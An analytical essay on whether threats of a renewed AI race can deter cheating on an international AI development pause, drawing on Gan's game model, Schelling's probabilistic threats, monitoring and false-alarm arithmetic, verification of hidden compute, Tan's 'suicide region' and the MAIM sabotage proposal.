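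A temporary lead may not be so valuable. In Gan's own simulation, B could cheat from the start of a 36-month pause and overtake A while A waited, but A would still be the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. B would lose its lead after A resumed development on schedule. This breach would not be decisive if only the final result counted, so Gan's game assumes that B could use its lead before losing it, for example to gain a military advantage.

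AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do all the cognitive work that humans can. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that the case for racing to build it treats the situation as a prisoners' dilemma and may overestimate what the winner would gain. If they are right, fewer governments would be tempted to cheat.

In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan (2025) makes the opposite assumption, that the first country to build AGI gains everything, while the second gets almost nothing and still shares in any catastrophe. Waiting is then worthless, because it leaves a country exposed to its rival's mistakes and gives it no part of its rival's success. Tan concludes that a greater danger does not slow such a race, since a catastrophe harms the winner and the loser equally and so does not change how much better it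 is to win than to lose.

Tan's players are already racing and decide when to deploy a system, but A's position after a breach would be similar. On these assumptions, A would respond to B's breach by racing again however large the catastrophe might be, and would not need chance to make its threat credible. This result depends on how bad it is to come second. People living under a rival's domination may have lost their independence, but they still have some of what a catastrophe would destroy. In Gan's game, waiting is attractive because A values surviving in second place.

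The two conditions can also hold when the countries are unequal. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models a frontrunner and a laggard that each choose between racing towards superintelligence and pausing. The model assumes that racing has a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe and varies how bad the catastrophe would be compared with the benefit of winning safely. For each country, the paper calculates how bad the catastrophe must be for the country to pause if its rival pauses, and how bad it must be for the country to pause even if its rival races.

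An ordinary threat would fail in "Subversion", one of their possible worlds. The frontrunner pauses because it fears a catastrophe and has a good chance of winning anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance to overtake. If A is the frontrunner, its lead makes it less willing to respond to a breach, and B can count on that. When the two are nearly level, both tend to race because each fears being overtaken more than the catastrophe.

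Roussel and colleagues also find that a mutual pause is stable at lower levels of danger when the winner's advantage is smaller. An agreement to share the benefits of AI could shrink that advantage. B would then have less to gain by cheating, so there would be less need for any threat, whereas a promise to punish B leaves the prize as large as before.

### How the danger may change during a pause

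Even if A's threat is credible when the agreement begins, it may not remain so. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* criticises the AI Futures Project's proposal on this point. It argues that if the agreement broke down, the race that followed would be much faster and more dangerous than if there had never been a pause, because chips and new techniques would have accumulated. Under the proposal, companies may research new algorithms but must publish them, and an international body decides which are too dangerous to use. According to the essay, a country that left the agreement could use all the banned techniques almost at once.

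Gan's simulation includes growth in computing power but not a stock of banned techniques. Gan also assumes that safety research steadily reduces the danger, which is why A's threat becomes credible after six months in the high-risk scenario. If safety research progresses as Gan assumes, A may become more willing to race as the pause goes on. But if unused chips and algorithms add danger faster than safety research removes it, A becomes less willing, and a threat that was credible in the first year could stop being credible by the third.

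## How large the chance must be, and what false alarms cost

In the altered version of Gan's game, A would not choose to race after a breach, but a 23 per cent chance of a race would still deter B. The rule behind that figure comes from chapter 7 of *The Strategy of Conflict*, where Schelling examined fractional threats, which are commitments to carry out a punishment with a stated probability below one. He assumed that a country could make such a commitment and asked how large the probability should be.

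### The smallest chance that deters

In Schelling's example, one player moves first and the other can threaten to punish the move. In a restraint agreement, B moves first by deciding whether to comply, and A threatens to race if B cheats.

| Outcome | Value to A | Value to B |
|---|---|---|
| B complies and nobody races | 1 | 0 |
| B cheats and A holds back | 0 | 1 |
| B cheats and both race | −Y | −X |

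The zeros and ones only set a scale, on which each country gives 1 to its best outcome and 0 to its second best. X and Y are positive numbers that measure how bad a race is. X is B's loss from ending up in a race instead of complying, divided by its gain from cheating unpunished. Y is A's further loss from racing instead of accepting B's lead, divided by the loss A has already suffered from B's cheating. Because Y is positive, A would rather accept B's lead than race once B has cheated, so the game is Chicken.

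Suppose a breach leads to a race with probability π. If B cheats, it gets 1 with probability 1 − π and −X with probability π. Complying is worth 0, so the threat deters if

(1 − π) − πX < 0, or π > 1/(1 + X)

If B would lose nine times as much from a race as it could gain by cheating, X is 9 and any chance above 10 per cent is enough. If the loss only equals the gain, the chance has to be above 50 per cent.

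### Reasons to threaten less than certainty

A could also deter B by threatening a race that is certain to follow, so A needs a reason to threaten only a chance of one. Schelling observed that a promise has to be kept when it works, so an overgenerous one is wasteful, whereas a threat has to be carried out only when it fails, so an excessive one may do the threatener no harm. If A is sure that nothing will go wrong, it can threaten a race that is certain to follow.

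Let P be the probability that B cheats despite the threat. A may have misjudged B's payoffs, its warning may not have reached B's leaders in a believable form, or B may be unable to stop a project it has already started. With probability 1 − P, B complies and A gets 1. With probability P, B cheats, and A then gets −Y with probability π and 0 otherwise. If A made no threat, B would cheat and A would get 0. The threat is therefore worth making only if

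(1 − P) − PπY > 0, or π < (1 − P)/(PY)

Suppose X and Y are both 9 and P is 20 per cent. The ceiling on π is 0.8/1.8, or about 0.44, and the floor is still 0.10. Just above the floor, A's expected payoff is 0.62. If A threatened to make a race certain, its expected payoff would be −1, which is worse than making no threat. A does best with π just above the floor, because in this model a higher π deters no better and lowers A's expected payoff when the threat fails. Once P exceeds about 53 per cent, the ceiling is below the floor and no threat is worth making.

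In Schelling's model, A could get the same result by carrying out a smaller punishment with certainty. Chance is useful when the punishment cannot be made smaller. In his example, someone who has a grenade but would prefer tear gas can threaten to set off the grenade with a suitable probability. A would not need a lottery if it had a penalty that it could reliably keep small, but a limited return to development may not stay limited.

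A threat can also go off when the other side has done nothing wrong, or before it has had time to comply. Schelling imagined a driver whose passenger, a hitchhiker, pulls out a gun. The driver speeds up and threatens to crash the car unless the hitchhiker throws the gun out of the window. The driver can make this threat only by driving dangerously, and the car may crash before the hitchhiker has understood. Schelling assumed that the risk of such an accident is proportional to π and wrote it as απ. A low α means that the threat rarely goes off by mistake. If B would otherwise comply, A gets 1 with probability 1 − απ and −Y with probability απ, so the threat is worth making only if

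(1 − απ) − απY > 0, or π < 1/[α(1 + Y)]

If Y is 9 and α is 0.2, the ceiling is 0.5. If α rises to 1, a compliant B is as likely to be punished as a cheating one, and the ceiling falls to 0.1. That leaves no room between the floor and the ceiling if X is also 9.

### Alarms that can be wrong

Accidents would also happen under a restraint agreement, mostly because A sees alarms rather than the breaches themselves. Let d be the probability that a breach sets off an alarm while A can still respond, and let f be the probability of an alarm during a review period in which B complies. Each alarm leads to a race with probability π, and the arithmetic is the same whatever determines whether the race happens.

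B now runs some risk of a race even if it behaves. Its expected payoff from complying is −πfX. If it cheats, it expects (1 − πd) − πdX. Complying is better if

(1 − πd) − πdX < −πfX, or π > 1/[d + (d − f)X]

With perfect monitoring, d is 1 and f is 0, and the floor is the same as Schelling's. Missed breaches raise the floor because a cheater may escape. False alarms raise it because complying gives B less safety. For A, f replaces α in the ceiling, which becomes 1/[f(1 + Y)].

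Suppose again that X = Y = 9, and that monitoring catches 60 per cent of breaches in time and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of periods. The floor on π is 1/(0.6 + 0.55 × 9), or about 0.18. The ceiling is 2, which has no effect because a probability cannot exceed 1. A would therefore accept a race after every alarm if the only alternative were to let B cheat. It would still do better with the smallest π that deters, because A loses ten times as much from each unwarranted race as it gains from a period of restraint.

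A should also allow for the chance that B cheats regardless. Combining both kinds of failure gives

π < (1 − P)/[(1 − P) × f(1 + Y) + P × dY]

If P is 20 per cent, the ceiling in the example is about 0.54, so A can choose any π between 0.18 and 0.54. But a race after every alarm would be worse than making no threat.

### How the risk builds up

At a π of 0.18, two innocent countries face a 0.9 per cent chance of an unwarranted race in each period (0.18 × 0.05), or about 9 per cent over ten periods. If every alarm brought a race, the chance over the same ten periods would be 40 per cent. With reviews every six months, ten periods would cover the five-year pause that the AI Futures Project proposes.

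A can reduce this risk further by improving the alarm. Multiplying the floor by f gives the smallest chance of an unwarranted race per period that still allows A to deter B:

1/[(d/f)(1 + X) − X]

Since d and f appear here only as a ratio, that ratio determines how much risk innocent countries must run at a given X. In the example, an alarm is 12 times as likely after a breach as without one. Suppose A makes its monitors more sensitive, so that they catch 90 per cent of breaches but also raise false alarms in 15 per cent of periods. The ratio falls to 6, and the ten-period risk doubles to 18 per cent. If A instead requires stronger evidence, it might catch only 30 per cent of breaches but have false alarms in 1 per cent of periods. The ratio rises to 30, and although π has to rise to 0.34, the ten-period risk falls to about 3 per cent. Monitoring that misses most breaches can therefore be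 safer, as long as it rarely raises false alarms.

An alarm is also weaker evidence than a ratio of 12 suggests. If A puts the chance that B is cheating in a given period at 5 per cent, an alarm should raise that estimate to only about 39 per cent. The better the threat works, the less often B cheats, and the more likely any particular alarm is to be false. If B never cheats, every race the threat causes is a mistake. A's leaders would know this when an alarm arrived, which gives them another reason not to race on purpose.

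These calculations treat each period separately. In a real agreement, a race would end all the later periods of restraint as well as the current one. B would therefore lose more from a race, so a smaller π would deter it, but each false alarm would also do more harm to both countries.

A breach may also last for several periods. Suppose B needs three periods to finish its model, and each brings a fresh 60 per cent chance of an alarm that A can still act on. The floor then falls from 0.18 to about 0.06, and the ten-period risk to innocent countries falls to about 3 per cent. These figures hold only if the chances are independent. If B has hidden the project so well that A's satellites miss it in the first period, they will probably miss it in the next two. False alarms can repeat too, because the metalworks that looked like a data centre in spring will still look like one in autumn unless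 inspectors have visited it and taken it off the list.

### Gan's numbers

The same method applies to Gan's payoffs. In the altered example, B gets 2.5 if it complies, 3.2 if it cheats and A does nothing, and 0.1 in a race. X is B's loss from a race (2.5 − 0.1 = 2.4) divided by its gain from cheating (3.2 − 2.5 = 0.7), or about 3.4. The floor on the overall chance that a breach leads to a race is therefore 23 per cent. If A catches half of breaches in time, π has to be at least about 0.45.

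The table repeats the calculation for more and less dangerous races, leaving Gan's other values unchanged. The second column is A's payoff from racing after a breach minus its payoff from waiting.

| Risk of catastrophe in a two-sided race | A's gain from racing after a breach | Overall chance of a race that deters B | π if A catches half of breaches in time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | +0.4 | 32% | 0.64 |
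| 50% | +0.1 | 28% | 0.56 |
| 60% | −0.2 | 25% | 0.50 |
| 70% | −0.5 | 23% | 0.45 |
| 90% | −1.1 | 19% | 0.38 |

As the race becomes more dangerous, A has less reason to start one on purpose, and a smaller chance of a race is enough to deter B. Where the second column is negative, B would not believe an ordinary threat. The chance needed to deter B falls quite slowly, though, and would still be 17.5 per cent if a race were certain to end in catastrophe, because Gan's values limit how much B has to lose. The one-in-twenty chance of general war in Schelling's example would be far too small here. A 5 per cent chance deters B only if its loss from a race would be 19 times what it could gain.

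A's position in the altered example is unusual. Racing would leave it only slightly worse off than waiting, so Y is about 0.26. Before any breach, A would want to commit to racing for certain if B cheated, unless it thought B more than 79 per cent likely to cheat anyway. A cannot make that commitment believable, because after a breach it would rather wait. A lottery would help A because B might believe it, and because a false alarm would then be less likely to start a race, which would leave A 2.4 worse off than restraint.

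In Gan's model, monitors never raise false alarms. If they did so in 5 per cent of review periods and caught half of all breaches, the necessary π would rise from 0.45 to 0.49. Two innocent countries would then face a 2.4 per cent chance of a race at each review.

Monitoring can deter breaches even if it would miss most of them. In Gan's baseline, catching 32 per cent of breaches makes cheating unprofitable, but a government that cheats anyway succeeds 68 per cent of the time. If A worries that B may not calculate so carefully, A will want monitoring that catches more than 32 per cent.

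### How well a secret project could hide

Nobody has measured d or f for a restraint agreement on AI, because no such agreement exists. But work published in 2025 and 2026 gives some idea of which breaches would be easy to find.

The chance of detecting a secret facility depends heavily on its size. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, measure size in H100-equivalents, each the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a common AI chip. They conclude that satellites can reliably find undisguised data centres down to about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which draw about 10 megawatts. A site of that size needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of only 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents has air-cooled chillers that resemble those on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

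In one test, a program that searches for data centres found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. The 10-megawatt figure comes from this single analysis, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Many breaches could be smaller than that. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues) proposes banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations and keeping any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents in a monitored facility. By a rough calculation, 1,000 H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in about a month. A run of that size would break the agreement in a building that satellites would probably miss, though it would not put B ahead by itself.

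B could also hide a larger site. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out concealed facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, although the largest would be difficult to hide. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) acknowledges that inspections would struggle to find data centres that are underwater or otherwise well hidden. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) noted that nobody had yet seriously investigated how detectable underwater data centres would be, and set out to examine their heat, sound and appearance.

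Electricity use could reveal a large site, but a government can generate its own electricity. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, which the reactors on some aircraft carriers can supply. The computing that chips do per watt also grows about 1.6-fold each year. If that continued for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts, close to the limit of what satellites can reliably find. If an agreement allowed chips to keep improving, d would therefore fall over time.

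Inspectors could count chips instead of searching for buildings. Very few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could follow new ones from the factory. Existing chips are harder to account for. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the research group Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips to an owner. They expect that investigators could trace many of the rest, but that perhaps a million would remain unaccounted for.

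Smuggling shows how detection works against people who are trying to avoid it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had evaded American export controls to bring between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000. If the median is right, less than half of the smuggled computing power left a public trace. This is only a loose guide to d, since governments know more than they publish, but an indictment can also come long after the chips are in use. An earlier estimate, in CNAS's *AI Chip Smuggling to China May Undermine U.S. National Security Interests* (2025), ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone. (CNAS is the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington.)

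Other researchers are more confident that a secret project would come to light. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. Its paper *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concludes that a combination of methods would make it highly unlikely that a cheater could keep training secret by spreading it across many small sites. In its scenario, the AI Futures Project put the chance that a covert project both stays hidden and advances fast enough to win at less than 10 per cent. This does not imply that A would find 90 per cent of secret projects, because some would remain hidden but be too slow to matter.

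The proposal in AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* relies more on human inspectors than on satellites. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the leading AI companies, with access to their buildings, messages, code and records of computing use. This could make d very high for a breach at a declared laboratory. It would raise d less for a project that the state runs elsewhere, though inspectors might notice if leading researchers stopped coming to work. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 methods of checking limits on research, and treats detecting covert projects as a separate problem from monitoring declared organisations.

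B could also break an agreement by finding better algorithms without adding chips, and a rival that watches only chips and data centres could miss this. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives the example of DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025. DeepSeek developed R1 for much less than American companies spent on their leading models, and credited advances in algorithms among other things. A rival could also misread what it sees. In another of the article's examples, the United States notices China stockpiling advanced chips and concludes that China is surging ahead, when it is only preparing a national cloud computing service.

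There is less evidence about f, but the number of innocent sites suggests that it could be high. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites an estimate of about 500 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide. Cryptocurrency mines, refrigerated warehouses and some factories have a similarly steady demand for electricity, and Koopmanschap and Barten mention 137 large mining sites in the United States. Suppose A monitors 500 innocent sites, and each has a one-in-1,000 chance per period of raising an alarm that A cannot clear up. The chance of at least one false alarm is then 39 per cent. To lower f to 5 per cent, A would have to reduce the chance for each site to about one in 10,000, which it could hardly do without the right to visit suspicious buildings.

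The next table shows what different rates of detection would mean, with X at 9 and f at 5 per cent.

| Chance that a breach raises a timely alarm (d) | Smallest π that deters | Chance of an unwarranted race over ten periods |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.12 | 6% |
| 60% | 0.18 | 9% |
| 30% | 0.39 | 18% |
| 15% | 0.95 | 39% |
| 10% | none | – |

A crash programme with hundreds of thousands of chips might belong in the top row. A hidden site of 10,000 H100-equivalents could belong anywhere in the table, and a better algorithm running on permitted machines probably belongs near the bottom. A single agreement would have to cover all three, and a π that deters the crash programme may not deter the use of a better algorithm.

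### When no chance is large enough

In the last row of the table, B would cheat even if every alarm led to a race. This happens when d + (d − f)X is less than 1, which means d below 14.5 per cent if X is 9 and f is 5 per cent. It also happens with any X if alarms are as likely without a breach as with one, because B then runs the same risk of a race whether or not it cheats.

Better monitoring cannot help if B has too little to fear from a race. With d at 60 per cent and f at 5 per cent, no value of π deters B unless its loss from a race would be at least 0.73 times its possible gain from cheating. If a government would rather race than comply, its X is negative, and even perfect monitoring and the certainty of a race would not keep it in the agreement.

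The smallest π that deters B may also be more than A can accept. Even if B is sure to respond to the threat, A needs alarms that are at least 1 + Y/(1 + X) times as likely after a breach as without one. With X and Y both at 9, the ratio of d to f has to exceed 1.9, which is not very demanding. But if A fears a race much more than B does, with Y at 99, it has to exceed 10.9, and monitoring with a ratio of 12 would barely be good enough. The requirement is stricter if B may cheat regardless of the threat. In the main example, where X and Y are 9, d is 0.6 and f is 0.05, no threat is worth making if P, the chance that B cheats regardless, is above 48 per cent.

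### Misjudged payoffs and leaders who accept risk

A has to choose π without knowing X. Schelling's formula for threats that may fail assumes two kinds of opponent, which he compared to two kinds of burglar. Those who steal for money respond to the risk of prison as expected, while those who steal for fun ignore any threat that could feasibly be made. Under this assumption, raising π doesn't change P. If burglars instead vary by degrees in how easily they are deterred, each increase in the risk deters a few more of them.

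Uncertainty about B can justify a π well above the minimum needed to deter a typical opponent. Suppose A thinks X is equally likely to be 4, 9 or 19, with Y still at 9, d at 0.6 and f at 0.05. A π just above 0.18 deters B in two of the three cases and gives A an expected payoff of about 0.28. Raising π to 0.36 deters B in all three cases and raises A's expected payoff to 0.82. But two innocent countries then face a 16 or 17 per cent chance of an unwarranted race over ten periods, instead of 9 per cent. A's uncertainty therefore makes the agreement more dangerous even if B turns out to be easy to deter.

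The largest disagreement may be about how dangerous AI is. Scher and colleagues collect some estimates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent, and the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio said 20 per cent. In a 2023 survey of researchers, 38 per cent gave at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI comes to outperform humans at every task. These estimates are for AI in general, not for a race between two countries, but governments could easily disagree as much about the danger of a race.

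Suppose A believes that a race has a 70 per cent risk of catastrophe and assumes that B agrees. With Gan's other values and half of breaches caught in time, A sets π slightly above 0.45. But if B puts the risk at 25 per cent, only a 40 per cent overall chance of a race would deter it, which requires a π of 0.80. B therefore cheats, and A faces a 23 per cent chance of a race that it considers far more dangerous than B does. A might do better to share its evidence about the danger before the agreement begins than to raise π afterwards.

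B's beliefs about monitoring matter in the same way. In the altered example, A can deter B only if B expects A to catch at least 23 per cent of breaches in time. If B's leaders trust their secrecy and put the figure at 20 per cent, they will cheat even if they expect a race after every alarm. The true figure of 50 per cent does not affect their decision. A could correct their mistake by revealing how much it can see, but that might also show them how to hide breaches.

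B may also gain from cheating even if its secret project fails. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argued that China would benefit from signing the agreement and running a covert project, whether or not the project succeeded, because the agreement would slow American progress. Such a government would lose less by being caught than A assumed, particularly if it expected the United States to restart slowly.

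Leaders may also differ in their attitude to risk. Gan assumes that governments are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about the average payoff. Suppose instead that B's leader values each outcome at the square of Gan's payoff, which makes the largest prize much more attractive than the others. In the altered example, the overall chance of a race needed to deter this leader rises from 23 to 39 per cent, and π rises from 0.45 to 0.78. For a cautious leader who values each outcome at the square root of the payoff, an overall chance of 14 per cent is enough, with a π of 0.28. Deterring two governments with the same technology and forecasts could therefore require very different threats.

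A leader's domestic position can matter even more. With X at 9 and perfect monitoring, complying is worth 0 to B and a race is worth −9, so the chance of a race has to exceed 10 per cent to deter B. If B's leader expects to lose power should the country stay behind in AI, complying might be worth −4 instead, and the chance would have to exceed 50 per cent. If complying is as bad for the leader as a race, no chance below certainty will deter B.

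## How a suspected breach could lead to a race or an attack that nobody chose

The calculations so far assume that A can choose π, the chance that an alarm leads to a race, but real governments cannot. If A's leaders would rather accept B's lead than race, any chance of a race has to come from people they do not fully control, such as officials who leak, legislators, company executives and foreign governments. Some of them could also push A towards sabotage or war.

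### When an alarm becomes public

In the summer of 1979 President Jimmy Carter was trying to persuade the Senate to approve SALT II, a treaty with the Soviet Union that limited long-range nuclear weapons. American intelligence then identified a Soviet combat brigade in Cuba. The news was about to leak, so the State Department told Frank Church, chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, who faced a difficult re-election campaign. Church called a press conference, demanded that the troops leave and postponed the hearings on the treaty. It then turned out that Soviet troops had been in Cuba since 1962 and that American officials had lost track of them. The Senate had still not voted on the treaty when the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December, and it never did.

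The brigade did not violate SALT II, and neither government wanted the treaty to fail. Both still kept more or less to its limits until 1986, so a treaty can fail without immediately starting a race.

A dispute about AI could begin in the same way. Suppose A's analysts disagree about a windowless building in B, and one of them leaks the more alarming interpretation to a newspaper. A's president may have good evidence that the building is a metalworks, but cannot publish it without revealing what A's satellites can see. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is also harder to count than soldiers or missiles, and that tests of what it can do are imprecise. Honest experts could therefore disagree for months about whether B is ahead.

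Some groups may have reasons to prefer an alarming interpretation of a suspected breach. American technology companies do much of the lobbying that portrays China as racing towards superintelligence. Rendall and colleagues compare this to earlier cases in which groups with inside knowledge and a stake in competition exaggerated a foreign threat.

The chance of a race may then depend more on how public an alarm is than on how good the evidence is. For example, a blurred photograph on a front page could be more likely to start a race than a solid but secret report. This weakens the threat, because B gains less safety by complying.

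Domestic pressure leaves something to chance only if its outcome is in doubt, for example because the legislature could vote either way on ending the agreement. If everyone knows that a president who tolerated a breach would lose the next election, the president has a personal reason to race, and B faces an ordinary threat.

Pressure does not always favour a race either. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay on deterring AI projects with threats of sabotage, notes that deep uncertainty about AI could make leaders cautious, or could make them assume the worst and act first. B cannot know in advance how A will react. That helps A's threat, but it also means that A's leaders are guessing how their own country would react.

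### Companies that resume early

The computers needed for a race would already be running during a pause. In Gan's model, a developer divides its chips between serving customers, safety research and building more capable systems. A developer going at full speed uses half its chips to build more capable systems and 5 per cent for safety research. During a pause, it would use more of its chips for customers, and it could switch them back without constructing anything.

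If executives in A believe, because of an alarm, that the agreement will soon end, each company has reason to move its best researchers back to model development, prepare training data and run experiments just below the limit. It may worry less about B than about a domestic competitor that prepares first. The companies can do all this without a government order, and some of it may be legal. Several of them may have begun a race before A's leaders decide to stay out of one.

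A company's own safety rules may let it relax its safeguards in response to a competitor. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework allowed this if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI first had to confirm that this had happened. It also had to announce the change, judge that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. A suspected breach would not have met these conditions. Such a rule covers a company's voluntary safeguards, so it would not entitle the company to exceed a legal limit on training. But it could make a race more dangerous once that limit no longer held.

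B may not distinguish between a company's decision and a government's. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) cite research on how Chinese military analysts reacted to AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that surpassed the best human Go players. The analysts treated the company's abilities as an extension of American state power. If B sees one laboratory in A preparing to resume, it may conclude that A's government has decided to resume. B may then resume too, which would turn a suspected breach into an actual race.

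### Precautions that look like cheating

A country that intends to comply still has reason to prepare for the other side's cheating. In Gan's model, a slow restart makes the agreement end sooner. Country A should therefore keep a team together, a cluster of chips free and its software up to date. To country B, this looks like a programme that could exceed the limit within days. B may respond with its own reserve programme, which A's analysts will find equally hard to explain.

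Better security creates a similar problem. If A's companies put their servers behind thicker walls and restrict access to their research, they may only want to stop thieves, but they would take the same steps to hide a breach. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) advise states not to protect their AI projects in ways that rivals could take for a drastic escalation. That advice is hard to follow because a developer with weak security may lose its models to spies.

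An agreement could also fail because of a third country. A 2020 survey counted 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, and Rendall and colleagues note that several of the people running them dismissed safety concerns. Suppose ten other countries join A and B, and each has a 2 per cent chance of leaving in any year, independently of the others. The chance that at least one leaves within five years is 64 per cent. Even if a small country's departure did not matter in itself, A or B could use it as a reason to leave too. When the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in 2019, it complained about Russian violations and also about China, which had never signed the treaty.

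A gains little leverage from this kind of risk if the risk is the same whether or not B cheats. Leaks and early moves by companies can give A more leverage, since a real secret project would probably produce more evidence, and more worrying evidence, than a metalworks. But A cannot measure those risks. If they are too small, B will cheat, and if they are too large, A would be safer without them.

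### Two lotteries

After an alarm, restraint may collapse, and the race that follows may end in disaster. The chance of a collapse depends largely on politics, while the race hazard, the chance that a race ends in disaster, depends largely on the technology and how carefully people use it.

In the altered version of Gan's game, the risk of catastrophe is 20 per cent if only B advances and 70 per cent if both countries do. A 23 per cent chance of a race is just enough to deter B, and it makes the total risk of catastrophe after a breach about 31 per cent (0.77 × 20 plus 0.23 × 70).

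A measure that makes a race less likely may not make it less dangerous. For example, if A's legislature agreed to wait for an inspection before voting, restraint would be less likely to collapse, but any race that did start would be just as dangerous. Better safety research would make a race less dangerous, but it would also make A more willing to start one on purpose and give B less to fear from one.

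Of the two, only uncertainty about the collapse can make A's threat credible.

### Whether a race can be called off

A race towards more capable AI would take months or years, so even if leaders had not chosen to start it, they might regain control before it did much harm. Gan's model gives some idea of how much time they would have. In its baseline, a single developer working at full speed would take 18 months to get from AI that can automate machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The chance of a catastrophe along the way is 75 per cent, a figure Gan takes from the AI Futures Project. Gan's formulas imply the following risks if development stops earlier.

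| Months at full speed | Chance that a catastrophe has happened |
|---|---|
| 6 | 4% |
| 12 | 15% |
| 15 | 29% |
| 18 | 75% |

Gan assumes that most of the danger comes in the last three months, but nobody has measured this. The calculation also covers only one developer, so it leaves out any danger that rivalry adds. But if the real risk follows a similar curve, two governments that started racing by mistake would have about a year to stop before the risk rose steeply.

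Schelling's threat depends on a danger that the players cannot simply end. During the first year of such a race, each government could order its own companies to stop, so each would have a last clear chance every month, but it could not order the other side to stop. Whichever country stopped first would give up the progress it had made, and the two would have to negotiate a new agreement right after the old one failed, perhaps with their inspectors expelled. They also would not have Gan's table, so a government might believe it was in month 6 when it was in month 14, like a climber on Schelling's slope who cannot see how steep the next step is.

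Any control the participants have at the start of such a race is partial, and they also lose much of it as progress speeds up. In Gan's baseline, the first half of the progress takes 15 months and the second half takes three, so talks that seemed to have plenty of time would suddenly have very little.

If B expects both sides to stop after six months, it has little to fear from a race, so a small chance of one will not deter it. But A also has less to fear, so it might deliberately resume development for a few months as a limited penalty. A short race would then serve the same purpose as the tear gas in Schelling's example, provided that A could count on ending it.

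### Tan's "suicide region"

Tan's model gives a reason to doubt that a race would stop near the end. Two countries are close to deploying AGI, and each compares being the first to deploy with being second. Let s be the probability that the system is safe, V the value of the prize, I the cost of deployment and D the damage from a catastrophe, which is the same for both countries. If the winner takes the whole prize, the payoffs are

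- for the country that deploys first: sV − (1 − s)D − I
- for the country that waits while the other deploys: −(1 − s)D

The term with D is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a country compares them. Deploying first is better whenever sV is greater than I, however large D is.

Suppose s is 0.6, V is 50, I is 10 and D is 100. A country that deploys first expects −20 and one that waits expects −40, so each wants to deploy even though it expects a loss. If D doubles to 200, the payoffs fall to −60 and −80, but deploying first is still better by 20.

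With these numbers, a country wants to be first if the prize is worth more than about 17, but deployment has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than about 83. Tan calls the range between these values the "suicide region." Doubling D raises the upper end to 150 and leaves the lower end unchanged, so a worse disaster widens the range of prizes for which countries deploy at an expected loss.

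This result depends heavily on Tan's assumption that if one country waits, its rival is certain to deploy at once, with the same risk. If neither country deployed, neither would pay for deployment or face a catastrophe, and both would get 0, which is better than −20 or −40. The model therefore describes two countries that have already lost any hope of stopping together. Tan recognises that good monitoring could change this for a while, because a country that knows its rival is far from ready has time to wait. But if monitoring shows that the rival is nearly finished, a country that is behind may rush out an unsafe system to avoid defeat.

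The size of the disaster matters again if waiting makes a disaster less likely. Suppose a rival that nobody is chasing takes more care, so that its system has a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe instead of 40 per cent. With D at 100, waiting is worth −25 and deploying −20, so a country still deploys. With D at 200, waiting is worth −50 and deploying −60, so it waits. The altered version of Gan's game likewise assumes that A keeps the risk down by staying out.

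A country would also rather wait if the loser received enough of the prize, which means more than a third in the example with D at 100. Tan therefore recommends agreements to share the benefits of AI, along with financial penalties for deploying an uncertified system.

Mutual distrust makes the race worse. Suppose each country thinks its own system has a 60 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 50 per cent. Raising D from 100 to 200 then increases the advantage of deploying first from 30 to 40, so a greater danger makes each country more eager to win. Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious accident short of a global disaster, would not stop a race by itself and could even speed it up. Governments may therefore be wrong to hope that such an accident would bring them back to negotiations.

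Tan's assumptions are extreme, but they fit the last months of a race better than the first months. If B's leaders expect a race to end this way, they have more reason to avoid starting one, which makes the threat stronger. A false alarm is also more dangerous, because it could start such a race.

### Sabotage instead of a race

Instead of racing, A could respond to a breach by damaging B's project. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that threats of such damage could keep the great powers from trying to dominate one another with AI. They called the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

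Their argument, as Hendrycks and Khoja restate it, is that any great power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into complete military superiority. It would have the means to interfere because advanced AI needs data centres that are too large and hot to bury easily, AI companies have weak security, and the supply of chips is fragile. Each power can therefore expect its rivals to wreck a project that threatens their survival, so it has less reason to start one.

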